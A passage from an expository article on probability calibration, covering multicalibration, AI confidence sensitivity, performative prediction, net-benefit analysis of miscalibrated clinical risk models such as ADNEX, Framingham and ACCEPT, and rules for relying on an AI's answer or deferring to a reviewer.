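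The estimated grouping regret explained about half of the variation in what these methods gained over isotonic regression (r² ≈ 0.5), while the ECE, the Brier score and the AUC each explained at most a tenth. The actual gains were mostly larger than the estimates, as expected, because the method detects only part of the grouping loss. Adding the calibration regret gave an estimate of the whole gain from fine-tuning, with an r² of 0.83, compared with 0.6 for the calibration regret alone. A developer can therefore get a fair idea of whether fine-tuning is worthwhile before doing it, at least for tasks like the yes-or-no judgements about hate speech that provided all the evidence.

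### Calibration within subgroups

Multicalibration is a goal between ordinary calibration and a correct probability for every individual. A multicalibrated score is calibrated both overall and within every subgroup that an efficient algorithm could pick out from the data. *Beyond Calibration* credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues (2018), and much of the interest in it comes from research on fairness. A model that overstates risk for women and understates it for men can look perfect on a calibration plot of all patients, but it is not multicalibrated.

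Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose a simple method of this kind, which reuses the regions from the estimate of grouping loss. It replaces each score with the event frequency among cases with the same score in the same region. In the invented example, it would replace 22% with 4% for patients without the marker and 40% for those with it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that decisions based on the corrected scores are at least as good on average as those based on ordinary recalibration. In the hate-speech test, the method used fewer resources than fine-tuning and stacking but produced smaller gains.

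The proof assumes the frequencies are known exactly, which becomes unrealistic as the regions get smaller. With five scores and 20 regions, each combination would average only ten of the 1,000 invented patients.

Subgroups matter especially when an AI assistant's users ask about different subjects, because grouping loss across all users becomes ordinary miscalibration for a user who asks about only one. Suppose an assistant states 80% confidence in every answer, and is right about 95% of programming questions and 65% of medical ones. If it gets equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall. But for a nurse who asks only medical questions, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and if the nurse's threshold for accepting an answer is 75%, the nurse will wrongly accept its answers.

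### Separating right answers from wrong ones

When an AI gives a probability for its own answer, the event is that the answer is right. An assistant that is right 66% of the time and always states 66% confidence is as uninformative as the model that gives every patient the event rate. It lacks metacognitive sensitivity, which Li and Steyvers define in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) as how well an AI's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. They measure it with an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Developers can often fix poor calibration after training, but fixing low sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

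Li and Steyvers consider a person who answers a question, sees the AI's answer and confidence, and keeps one of the two answers. If all mistakes are equally bad, the person should accept the AI's answer whenever it is more likely to be right than their own. The person's own chance of being right is therefore the decision threshold, and the final accuracy is:

share of cases where the person accepts a right answer from the AI + person's own accuracy × share of cases where the person rejects the AI's answer

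Suppose the person is right 55% of the time on their own. With the assistant that always states 66% confidence, the person does best by accepting every answer, and is right 66% of the time. If the AI's confidence perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, the person could accept the 66% that are right and answer the rest alone, for an accuracy of 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.55, or about 85%. With confidence that informative, even an AI that is right only 55% of the time would be more useful than the assistant that always states 66%, because the person's accuracy would be about 80%.

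To test this, Li and Steyvers showed 110 people three-second animations of moving dots in four colours and asked which colour was most common. Participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw those of a simulated AI, and could then change their own. Each person did this 100 times with one of five AIs. The last column of the table applies the theory to someone who is right 55% of the time and equally unsure about every animation.

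| AI's accuracy | AI's sensitivity (AUC) | People's accuracy before advice | After advice | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

Among people whose AI was right 66% of the time, their accuracy after advice rose steadily with the AI's sensitivity. The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three of the four AIs that were more accurate, and the differences were statistically significant after controlling for whether each person's first answer was right.

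However, the conditions were favourable for learning how far to trust the AI's confidence, because participants saw the correct answer after every animation. Someone who asks an assistant for legal advice may never find out whether it was right. The theory also assumes that people know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, so it describes what they could achieve with a well-calibrated assistant, or with one whose miscalibration they have learned to correct for.

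Developers may also rarely have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers calculated both for many open language models and found that the two had a correlation of 0.84 on a reading comprehension test, so the more accurate models usually had more informative confidence too.

### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Many medical models predict something that treatment can change, such as a heart attack or death. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains, a prediction that influences the outcome can make itself wrong or make itself come true. Computer scientists call this performative prediction. By contrast, a biopsy doesn't affect whether a patient already has cancer, and accepting an AI's answer to a factual question doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

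*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients who benefited from it.

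The following numbers are invented. There are 100 patients of each kind, and the hospital treats those with a predicted survival above 50%.

| Tumour | Survival with radiotherapy | Survival without it | Model's prediction | Survival once the hospital uses the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |

The model was perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records, but using it causes 20 additional deaths within six months. Its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the difference in survival between the two kinds of patient grows. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

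A calibration plot would show that something had changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% survive. But recalibrating the model on the new data would make matters worse. It would then predict 20% for these patients, they would still not get radiotherapy, and 20% of them would survive. The model would be perfectly calibrated, but patients would still be dying because of how it is used. Its Brier score would also be better than when everyone got the treatment (0.20 against 0.24), because an outcome that happens to 80% of a group is easier to predict than one that happens to 60%. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls a model performatively stable when retraining it on the data that its own use produces no longer changes it, as would be the case here.

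Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a related result about models that nobody has recalibrated. Suppose doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now treat according to a model that was calibrated on the old data. The model stays calibrated only if, for every group of patients, the treatment stays the same or changing it doesn't affect the outcome. They conclude that a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for the treatment decision. This applies only when the treatment is meant to change the predicted outcome. A model for choosing whom to biopsy can stay calibrated and still be very useful.

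By the same reasoning, a model can look less well calibrated when its predictions help patients. Suppose it correctly predicts that some patients have a 30% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors prescribe a drug to everyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, and the drug cuts these patients' risk to 20%. The model now seems to overstate their risk by ten percentage points. If someone recalibrates it to predict 20% for them, doctors will stop prescribing the drug and their risk will go back up to 30%.

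Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many combinations of risks and treatment effects, and found that models could be harmful and have a rising AUC without extreme values. Their theory covers only a simple situation, with one yes-or-no feature and a previous policy that was the same for everyone, but the same mistake also occurs with real models. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1990s model intended to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. It gave patients with asthma a low risk of death, probably because hospitals had treated them intensively. Their risk was low under that care, but would probably have risen if doctors had used the prediction as a reason to send them home.

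Adding the treatment to the model as another input doesn't solve the problem. PREDICT, a model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand, estimates a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years for a 75-year-old woman who smokes and takes medication for her blood pressure. If a doctor changes the entry to "no medication", the estimate falls to 11%, but stopping the drug would not make her safer. The estimate falls because people who take the drug are more likely to have been ill already, and the model attributes part of that extra risk to the drug.

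For decisions about treatment, van Geloven and colleagues recommend models that estimate each patient's risk with and without the treatment, which they call prediction under interventions. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would predict 60% survival either way for slow-growing tumours, and 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones, so the hospital would know whom to treat. These estimates require data from randomised trials, or observational data detailed enough to account for why doctors treated some patients and not others. To find out whether using a model helps patients, van Amsterdam and colleagues propose giving a random selection of doctors access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

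## Clinical validation studies where miscalibration did and did not matter

A miscalibrated model can still be worth using, but it can also lose so much net benefit that a clinic would do better without it. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, used simulations to find out when this happens. They call a model clinically harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit is lower than that of a default strategy, either acting on everyone or acting on no one.

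### The 2015 simulations

Each simulated patient had one predictor, which could represent a blood marker. Its values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on zero for patients without the event and on a higher value for patients with it. The further apart the two curves were, the better the model could rank patients. Six distances gave AUCs from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.998. The event rate was 1%, 20% or 70%. Each setting had 500,000 patients, so random variation had almost no effect on the results.

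Van Calster and Vickers chose the curves themselves, so they could calculate every patient's true risk and then distort it in four ways. Overestimation and underestimation shift every risk up or down by the same amount on the log-odds scale. Overfitting and underfitting keep the average right but change the spread. Overfitted risks are too close to 0 and 1, and underfitted risks are too close to the event rate. None of these distortions changes the AUC.

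The table shows the effect of overestimation and underestimation, calculated directly from the design, when the event rate is 20% and the AUC is 0.76. The overestimating model multiplies each patient's true odds by about 2.7, so a true risk of 10% becomes a stated risk of 23%. The underestimating model divides the odds by the same number, so 10% becomes 4%.

| Threshold | Better default strategy | Calibrated model | Overestimating model | Underestimating model |
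|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.158 (everyone) | 0.160 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| 10% | 0.111 (everyone) | 0.126 | 0.117 | 0.103 |
| 20% | 0 (either) | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 30% | 0 (no one) | 0.046 | 0.000 | 0.023 |
| 40% | 0 (no one) | 0.026 | −0.029 | 0.010 |

The underestimating model does harm at thresholds of 5% and 10%, and the overestimating model does harm at 40%. Everywhere else in the table, miscalibration reduces net benefit, but the model is still at least as good as the defaults. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern in all their settings. A model can be harmful if it underestimates risk at a threshold below the event rate or overestimates risk at a threshold above it.

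A short calculation explains this rule. A model differs from acting on everyone only in the patients it leaves alone. If these make up a share s of all patients, and a fraction f of them have the event, the model's net benefit minus that of acting on everyone is:

s × (t − f) / (1 − t)

Using the model is therefore worse than acting on everyone exactly when f is greater than t. All the patients it leaves alone have stated risks below t, so f can exceed t only if the model underestimates their risk. At a threshold of 10%, the underestimating model in the table leaves 68% of patients alone, and 11.1% of those patients have the event. Similarly, using a model is worse than acting on no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is below t. Those patients all have stated risks at or above t, so the model must be overestimating their risk.

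When the decision threshold is below the overall event rate, acting on everyone is a better default than acting on no one, so the danger is underestimating risk. When the threshold is above the event rate, acting on no one is the better default, and the danger is overestimating risk.

An overfitted model understates low risks and overstates high ones, so it can do harm at thresholds on both sides of the event rate. An underfitted model makes the opposite errors. If it predicts a risk below a low threshold, the patient's true risk is even lower, so not intervening is correct, but too few patients fall below the threshold. In the simulations, underfitting reduced net benefit, sometimes almost to the level of the default strategies, but never below it. A developer with too little data to get the spread of predictions right is therefore safer with predictions that are too close to the event rate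 than too far from it.

Better discrimination reduces the harm from miscalibration. At a threshold of 10%, the underestimation in the table moves 36% of patients to the wrong side. With an AUC of 0.86, the same error moves only 21%, because fewer patients have risks near the threshold. The error then lowers net benefit from 0.143 to 0.130, which is still above the 0.111 for acting on everyone.

Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit is less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold is close to the event rate. This is true of overfitted and underfitted models, whose calibration curves cross the diagonal near the event rate. The most overfitted model's curve crossed it at 28% when the event rate was 20%. But it is not true of the underestimating model in the table, which loses the most net benefit at a threshold of 20%. A calibrated model has its largest advantage over the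 defaults at that threshold, so a miscalibrated one can lose a lot and still do no worse than they do.

The simulations also cover errors in which low predicted risks are accurate but those above the event rate are too high. This can happen when the development data include few high-risk patients. With an event rate of 1%, the error reduced net benefit at thresholds above 1%, which is consistent with the rule.

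### Models that did worse than a default strategy

The same paper applies the method to real patients with testicular cancer. When one form of the disease has spread and been treated with chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the back of the abdomen because they may still contain tumour. If the nodes contain only benign tissue, the operation does no good. The model predicts the probability that the tissue is benign, so surgeons who act on a high prediction leave the nodes in place.

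Van Calster and Vickers built the model on 150 patients from a Norwegian hospital, 52% of whom had only benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients from Indiana, where the figure was 27%. The AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.77. The calibration slope was 0.53, so the predictions were much too extreme. Using the model was worse than acting on everyone at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than acting on no one at thresholds from 65% to 90%.

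The paper doesn't say which thresholds surgeons would use, but probably only the higher range matters, because leaving a tumour behind is presumably worse than operating needlessly. If it is four times as bad, the threshold for leaving the nodes in place is 80%, and at that threshold the patients would be better off if the surgeons ignored the model and operated on all of them. A threshold of 15% would suit only a surgeon who considered a needless operation almost six times as bad as a missed tumour.

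Recalibrating the model removed the harm at every threshold. Van Calster and Vickers fitted and tested the correction on the same 315 patients, so it might work less well for new ones. Still, the model ranked patients well enough to be useful, and the harm came only from its miscalibrated probabilities.

The NICE version of the Framingham score, which estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, did harm at the threshold British doctors used for prescribing statins. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* (Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues, 2011) gives that threshold as 20% at the time. Van Calster and Vickers cite a validation by Collins and Altman in British general practices, where 6.6% of women and 8.7% of men developed the disease. The score overestimated risk in both sexes and was harmful at thresholds of around 20% and higher.

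A negative net benefit at 20% means that fewer than one in five of the people the score selects would develop the disease. For a doctor who thinks treatment is worthwhile only above a 20% risk, prescribing statins to nobody would be better than prescribing them to this group. A threshold of 10% would be outside the harmful range, although using the score would still lead to some unnecessary treatment.

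Another Framingham model, which predicts high blood pressure, had a similar problem in the Norwegian HUNT Study. In *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning*, it ranked people about as well as new models trained on Norwegian data but overestimated their risk. Its net benefit was consistently lower than that of the new models and became negative at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration, its decision curve was close to that of the best new model. Most of the new models' advantage came from better calibration.

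Doctors could use either of two prostate cancer models to decide whether to biopsy a man with an abnormal blood test or physical examination. In the validation data that Van Calster and Vickers cite, 40.7% of the men had cancer. The Sunnybrook model underestimated risk below this rate, and at some risk thresholds for biopsy in that range, using it was worse than biopsying every man. The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial (PCPT) model overestimated risk above this rate, and at some thresholds in that range, using it was worse than biopsying no one.

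The Sunnybrook error matters more because many men would accept a biopsy at a risk well below 40%, and few would require a higher risk. Still, PCPT is not a good choice. Its AUC was only 0.61, compared with 0.67 for Sunnybrook, and it also did no better than biopsying everyone unless the threshold was above about 30%. Calibration plots alone would not have shown whether to use either model.

### Large errors that changed few outcomes

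Van Calster and colleagues found that ADNEX did better than both default strategies, treating every patient and treating none, across the clinicians' thresholds of 5% to 40%, even though it underestimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. By the rule, this underestimation could have made the model harmful, because those thresholds are all below the event rate of 49%.

At the commonly recommended 10% threshold, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.443, compared with 0.428 for advanced surgery on everyone. It assigns 316 of the 894 women in the validation study to conservative surgery, and 20 of them (6.3%) have a malignant tumour. This is more than the model predicts for them but still below 10%, so conservative surgery remains the right choice for the group as a whole. This underestimate does little harm partly because ADNEX ranks women by risk so well (AUC 0.91).

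Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the model. The table uses their figures, but the numbers of women after recalibration are calculated from the reported sensitivity and specificity.

| Measure | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Malignant tumours above the 10% threshold (of 434) | 414 | 427 |
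| Benign tumours above the 10% threshold (of 460) | 164 | 269 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration cuts the ECE by four fifths and moves another 118 women, about one in eight of those in the study, above the threshold for advanced surgery, but it barely changes the net benefit. Only 13 of the 118 (11%) have a malignant tumour. For a surgeon with a threshold of 10%, advanced surgery on such a group does almost exactly as much harm as good.

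The regret formula predicts this result, since the loss depends on how far the observed frequency is from the threshold. The example also shows why counting changed decisions can mislead. A hospital manager would notice the 105 additional needless operations more easily than the 13 additional women whose cancer gets the right surgery. But if treating one malignant tumour correctly justifies nine needless operations, the 13 women justify 117, slightly more than the 105. A surgeon with a somewhat higher threshold might have preferred the original probabilities for the same women.

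A model with strong discrimination can also be useful when its relative error is larger. In an illustrative study of 1,000 men, a model for high-grade prostate cancer had an AUC of 0.82, but true risks were about 50% higher than predicted, so about 15% of the men with a predicted risk close to 10% had high-grade cancer. Using the model still had a higher net benefit than biopsying everyone, by 0.014 at a risk threshold of 10% and 0.063 at 20%. At 5%, the difference was only 0.002, too small to distinguish from chance in a study of that size.

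The Liverpool Lung Project risk model helps choose people for lung cancer screening with CT scans. In a cohort from Harvard, about 30% more people had cancer than the model predicted, and its AUC of 0.76 was only slightly better than the 0.74 for years of smoking. Even so, its net benefit was higher than that of screening everyone or choosing people by how long they had smoked, across the whole range of reasonable thresholds. The comparison doesn't show how much more useful a recalibrated version would be.

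The eFalls model underestimated risk by even more and still did no harm. It was built for people aged 65 and over and uses health records to predict whether a person will need hospital care for a fall or fracture in the next 12 months. *Extending eFall risk prediction to working-age adults* (Chen, Marino and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 32,410 younger adults at an NHS trust in Wakefield that provides mental health and learning disability services. The model predicted about 418 falls and 670 happened, a ratio of 1.60. The calibration slope was 1.22, so the predictions were also somewhat too close together.

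Chen and colleagues recalibrated the model, which brought both numbers to 1.00. This raised net benefit only slightly at thresholds from 10% to 25%, which they consider the right range for offering fall prevention. The event rate was about 2%, far below these thresholds, so underestimation could not make the model worse than a default strategy. It only made the model miss some people who should have had help.

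However, when the event is this rare, a "slightly higher" net benefit may be a sizeable share of what is achievable, even if the difference is hard to see on a plot. Net benefit can't exceed the event rate, so even a perfect model would reach only 0.021 here. The same model had erred in the opposite direction in older adults in nearby Bradford, predicting more than twice as many falls as occurred. Finding that an error is harmless in one population therefore doesn't show that the model's error will be harmless in another.

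### Recalibrating a tool already in use

The effect of recalibration can also vary widely between decisions based on the same tool. ACCEPT, which doctors can use as a web application, predicts flare-ups in people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). *ACCEPT 3.0* (Lim, Mehareen and colleagues, 2026) tested the previous version on 5,181 patients from 18 countries. That version predicted an average 12-month risk of 45% for a moderate or severe flare-up, but the observed risk was 26%. For severe flare-ups alone, the predicted risk was 16% and the observed risk was 8%.

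The observed risk of a moderate or severe flare-up ranged from 11% in South Korea to 46% in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, which was part of the difficulty. Lim and colleagues therefore gave each country its own correction, along with a shared correction to the spread. The observed-to-expected ratio for moderate or severe flare-ups rose from 0.57 to 0.99. The table shows the net benefit before and after these corrections.

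| Outcome | Threshold | Treating everyone | ACCEPT 2.0 | ACCEPT 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe flare-up | 5% | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Moderate or severe flare-up | 10% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Moderate or severe flare-up | 20% | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.12 |
| Severe flare-up | 5% | 0.03 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Severe flare-up | 10% | −0.022 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Severe flare-up | 20% | −0.15 | 0.003 | 0.006 |

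(For treating everyone at a 5% risk of a severe flare-up, the article prints 0.003, but an event rate of 8% gives about 0.03.)

Inhaled drugs are fairly safe, so a doctor might prescribe them at a flare-up risk of 5%. At that threshold, correcting the model's large overestimate of moderate or severe flare-ups has no measurable benefit, and neither the original nor the recalibrated model does better than treating everyone. A threshold of 20% may suit an expensive biologic drug better. At 20%, recalibration increases net benefit by 0.035, which is equivalent to treating 35 more patients per 1,000 who would otherwise have a flare-up, without treating any more patients unnecessarily.

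The old version also follows the harm rule. Its net benefit was negative at thresholds above 33% for moderate or severe flare-ups and above 24% for severe ones. Both thresholds are higher than the corresponding event rate, as expected for a model that overestimates risk.

Better calibration probably does not account for the whole gain. Applying a different correction for each country changes how patients from different countries rank against each other, and the AUC for moderate or severe flare-ups rose from 0.73 to 0.75. The researchers also evaluated the new version on the same data they had used to recalibrate it, which they acknowledge may make its performance look better than it is. They recommend separate validation in each country, particularly because some countries contributed very few patients (Norway had 39).

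Lim and colleagues cite a much larger study in which Gulati and colleagues validated cardiovascular models. It found that many of the models did not transfer well to new populations and that using them carried a substantial risk of harm. Adjusting the models to the new population's average risk reduced that danger. This suggests that the harmful models in the 2015 paper weren't isolated cases.

Some models remain useless after recalibration. *External validation and logistic recalibration of POSSUM and P-POSSUM* evaluates two surgical risk scores in patients having part of the liver removed. At every threshold from 5% to 50%, recalibrated POSSUM was no better than assuming that every patient would have a complication serious enough to need treatment. The reported net benefits imply that about 75% of the patients did. To be useful at these thresholds, a score would have to identify patients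 whose risk is much lower than 75%, and POSSUM evidently didn't identify enough of them.

*Segmentation-Guided Hybrid Deep Learning for Pulmonary Nodule Detection and Risk Prediction* compares calibrated and uncalibrated versions of a research system that estimates whether a nodule on a lung scan is malignant. The calibrated version had a higher net benefit, most clearly at thresholds from 10% to 40%, where doctors decide on follow-up scans and biopsies. But the reported ECE of 0.209 is very high for a system the paper describes as generally well aligned with true risks. An average error of that size would contribute at least 0.044 to the Brier score, over half of the reported 0.083. Either the system is still badly miscalibrated or one of the figures is wrong, so the result is weak evidence about what calibration can achieve.

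Evidence is also incomplete for some of the most widely used systems. The Epic Sepsis Model gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. By August 2025, 731 American hospitals were using the second version, according to its developer. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. The paper included calibration plots in a supplement but did not report net benefit, so it can't show whether recalibration would improve care.

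The results from Wong and colleagues do allow part of the calculation. For each health system, they chose the cut-off that caught 60% of sepsis cases. The share of visits above the cut-off that involved sepsis ranged from 13% at the University of Michigan to 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. Alerts at this cut-off are better than no alerts only if the hospital's threshold is below that share. For the alerts to meet this condition at Michigan, staff would have to accept almost seven needless evaluations for each patient with sepsis.

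The cut-off was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though each health system had tuned the model to its own patients. A hospital that sets the cut-off from its own records, as the researchers did, doesn't need the scores to be calibrated. But if Michigan had used Emory's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

### Comparing models that share an error

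Miscalibration can matter less for deciding which of two models is better than for deciding whether either is worth using. Rapsomaniki and colleagues studied this by comparing two models on data from 171,175 people in 53 cohort studies of cardiovascular disease. The simpler model used age, year of birth, sex and region, and the other also used blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking.

Net benefit was the number of years of life free of cardiovascular disease that statins would add, minus the cost of treatment converted into the same unit. With a threshold of 20%, the simple model's net benefit was 1.58 years per 1,000 people over ten years and the fuller model's was 3.04, a difference of 1.46.

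Both models used the average risk for each region, so they were poorly calibrated in studies whose participants had unusually high or low risks. Calibration improved when the researchers gave each study its own baseline risk. Rapsomaniki and colleagues conclude that the poorer calibration lowered both models' net benefit but hardly affected the difference between them.

The design of the 2015 simulations gives a similar result. Suppose one model has an AUC of 0.76, adding a marker raises the AUC to 0.79, and the event rate and threshold are both 20%.

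| Calibration | Model without the marker | Model with the marker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both calibrated | 0.077 | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Both overestimate | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.011 |
| Only the model with the marker overestimates | 0.077 | 0.059 | −0.017 |

When both models overestimate risk in the same way, each loses about a third of its net benefit, but the model with the marker stays ahead by roughly 0.01. A researcher who only has to choose between them would make the right choice without recalibrating either. But the better model may still not be worth using. At a threshold of 40%, the same overestimation gives the model with the marker a net benefit of −0.013 and the other model −0.029, so a clinic should use neither.

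The last row shows how comparing models can mislead when their errors differ. The marker contains useful information, but a researcher would conclude that it makes decisions worse. Van Calster and Vickers found this in their own comparisons, and note that the reverse can also happen. If researchers compare an unadjusted old model with a new one fitted to their own data, the old model's miscalibration makes the new marker look more valuable than it is.

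Unequal calibration can distort a ranking of risk scores, as a comparison in early stomach cancer shows. After doctors remove a tumour through an endoscope, some patients need further surgery because the cancer may have reached their lymph nodes. *External validation and comparison of five prediction models for lymph node metastasis* tests scores that estimate this risk. The eCura system was useful at thresholds from 2% to 13%, and an 11-point score only from 2% to 6%. After recalibration, the decision curves of all five were nearly the same. A hospital using the published probabilities would have been right to choose eCura for its better curve, but if it had recalibrated the scores to its own patients, the choice would hardly have mattered.

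Rapsomaniki and colleagues also describe a situation where a miscalibrated model seems to do better than a calibrated one. Suppose a drug is so cheap and safe that everyone should take it, but guidelines reserve it for people with a risk above 20%. A model that overestimates risk produces a better result than an accurate one because it gets the drug to more people. The fault is in the threshold, which is much too high for such a cheap and safe drug. Correcting the model's probabilities without lowering the threshold would leave patients worse off.

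## Accepting the AI's answer or sending the case to a person

The method used for the clinical models also works when the event being predicted is that an AI's answer is right. But the threshold for accepting the answer then also depends on how often the person reviewing a referred case would be wrong.

### The rule for relying or referring

Let q be the chance that the AI's answer is right. An error costs L, whoever makes it. A review costs r, and the reviewer is right with probability a. A user who relies on the answer loses L only if it is wrong, so the expected cost of relying is:

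(1 − q) × L

A user who refers the case always pays for the review, and also loses L if the reviewer is wrong. The expected cost of referring is:

r + (1 − a) × L

Relying is at least as good when the first cost is no higher than the second. Dividing both by L and rearranging gives the rule:

rely when q ≥ a − r/L

Because a review costs something, the AI can be a little less accurate than the reviewer and still be the better choice.

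C. K. Chow published a version of this rule in 1970, for machines that can reject a case instead of classifying it. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and a loss of c to a rejection, so the machine should reject a case when its best answer has a probability below 1 − c of being right. This is the rule above with a = 1 and c = r/L. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) also describes Chow's rule as the special case in which the second decision maker is always right.

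Suppose an error costs $100, a review costs $5 and the reviewer is right 90% of the time. The threshold for relying on the AI is 0.90 − 5/100 = 0.85, and referring a case costs $5 + $10 = $15 on average. The AI states 95% confidence, so the user relies on its answer. If answers with that confidence are right 88% of the time, relying costs $12 on average, which is less than referring, so the overconfidence does no harm. If they are right only 80% of the time, relying costs $20 on average, and the user loses $5 per case by not referring.

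This loss is the calibration regret, with b + h equal to L. Understated confidence can also cause it. If the AI states 80% confidence but is right 90% of the time, the user sends the case to a person at a loss of 15, when accepting the AI's answer would have meant an average loss of 10.

The table shows how the threshold changes with reviewer accuracy and the cost of an error. In every row, a review costs 5 and the AI states 95% confidence.

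| Cost of an error | Reviewer is right | Threshold | Cost of referring | Loss if 95% is really 88% | Loss if 95% is really 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 0.93 | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| 100 | 90% | 0.85 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.75 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.65 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 0.895 | 105 | 15 | 95 |

With a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, even the larger overconfidence does no harm, because the reviewer is no more accurate than the AI. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer rises as errors become more serious, but never above a, the reviewer's accuracy. A user should not send a case to someone who is right 90% of the time if the AI is right 91% of the time, no matter how much is at stake. This limit doesn't appear in Chow's rule, which treats the reviewer as perfect, so the threshold approaches 100% as errors become more serious.

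The earlier guarantee from the ECE also applies here, so miscalibration adds at most L × ECE to the average loss per case. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) reports an ECE of 2.0% for a model that gives a probability to each option on a fixed list. If the true ECE on a user's own cases were that low, and each error caused a loss of 100, miscalibration would add at most 2 to the average loss per case.

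The rule treats all wrong answers as equally harmful. If the AI's errors are mostly missed tumours and the reviewer's are mostly false alarms, the user has to compare the expected harm from relying on each, not just their chances of being right.

### When the reviewer's accuracy varies

Using a single threshold also means assuming that the reviewer is equally accurate on every case. Suppose half the cases are routine and half are rare, and the reviewer is right on 99% of the routine ones and 81% of the rare ones. The reviewer's average accuracy is still 90%, which gives a threshold of 0.85 if an error costs 100 and a review costs 5. But once the reviewer's expected errors are included, referring a routine case costs 6 and referring a rare one costs 24.

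If the AI is right on 80% of both kinds, relying on it costs 20 per case on average. A user with the single threshold refers every case, which is the better choice for routine cases but adds 4 to the cost of each rare one. If the AI is right on 90% of both kinds, relying on it costs 10 per case on average. The same user then relies on it for every case, which is the better choice for rare cases but adds 4 to the cost of each routine one. Recalibrating the AI's confidence would not help, because it is perfectly calibrated in both situations.

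The user therefore needs two estimates for each case, the AI's chance of being right and the reviewer's. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) proves that when reviews are free and all errors are equally bad, the best policy is to follow the AI or reviewer most likely to be right about that case. It extends a result that Mozannar and Sontag proved for a single expert in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends the same result to experts whose accuracy changes over time.

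An overall accuracy figure for reviewers can mislead even if nobody sorts the cases by type, because questions that are hard for the AI may also be hard for people. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time overall might be right on only 75% of the cases where the AI states low confidence, and the threshold for those cases would be 0.70.

To estimate a reviewer's accuracy by type of case, someone has to record the reviewer's answers and later find out the correct ones. A hospital can do this by having several doctors read the same scans, but most users of an AI assistant have no such records. Once a referral rule is in use, the records also omit the cases where users accept the AI's answer, because reviewers no longer see them.

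### Learned referral in medicine

Medical researchers built systems that learn when to refer a case to a person well before language models stated their confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) describes a mammography system that handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to radiologists. It also describes a method that learns when to trust a model over a clinician. Computer scientists use the term "learning to defer" for training the classifier and the referral rule together.

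According to *Answer or Defer?*, these methods fit their scores to data that resemble the cases they will be used on, and their decisions shift when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of scans with a tumour and 90% of scans without one. If half the patients have a tumour, both of its answers are right 90% of the time, so a user who requires an 85% chance of being right can accept either. If one patient in ten has a tumour, "no tumour" is right 99% of the time but "tumour" only 50% of the time, so the user should send every "tumour" case to a person.

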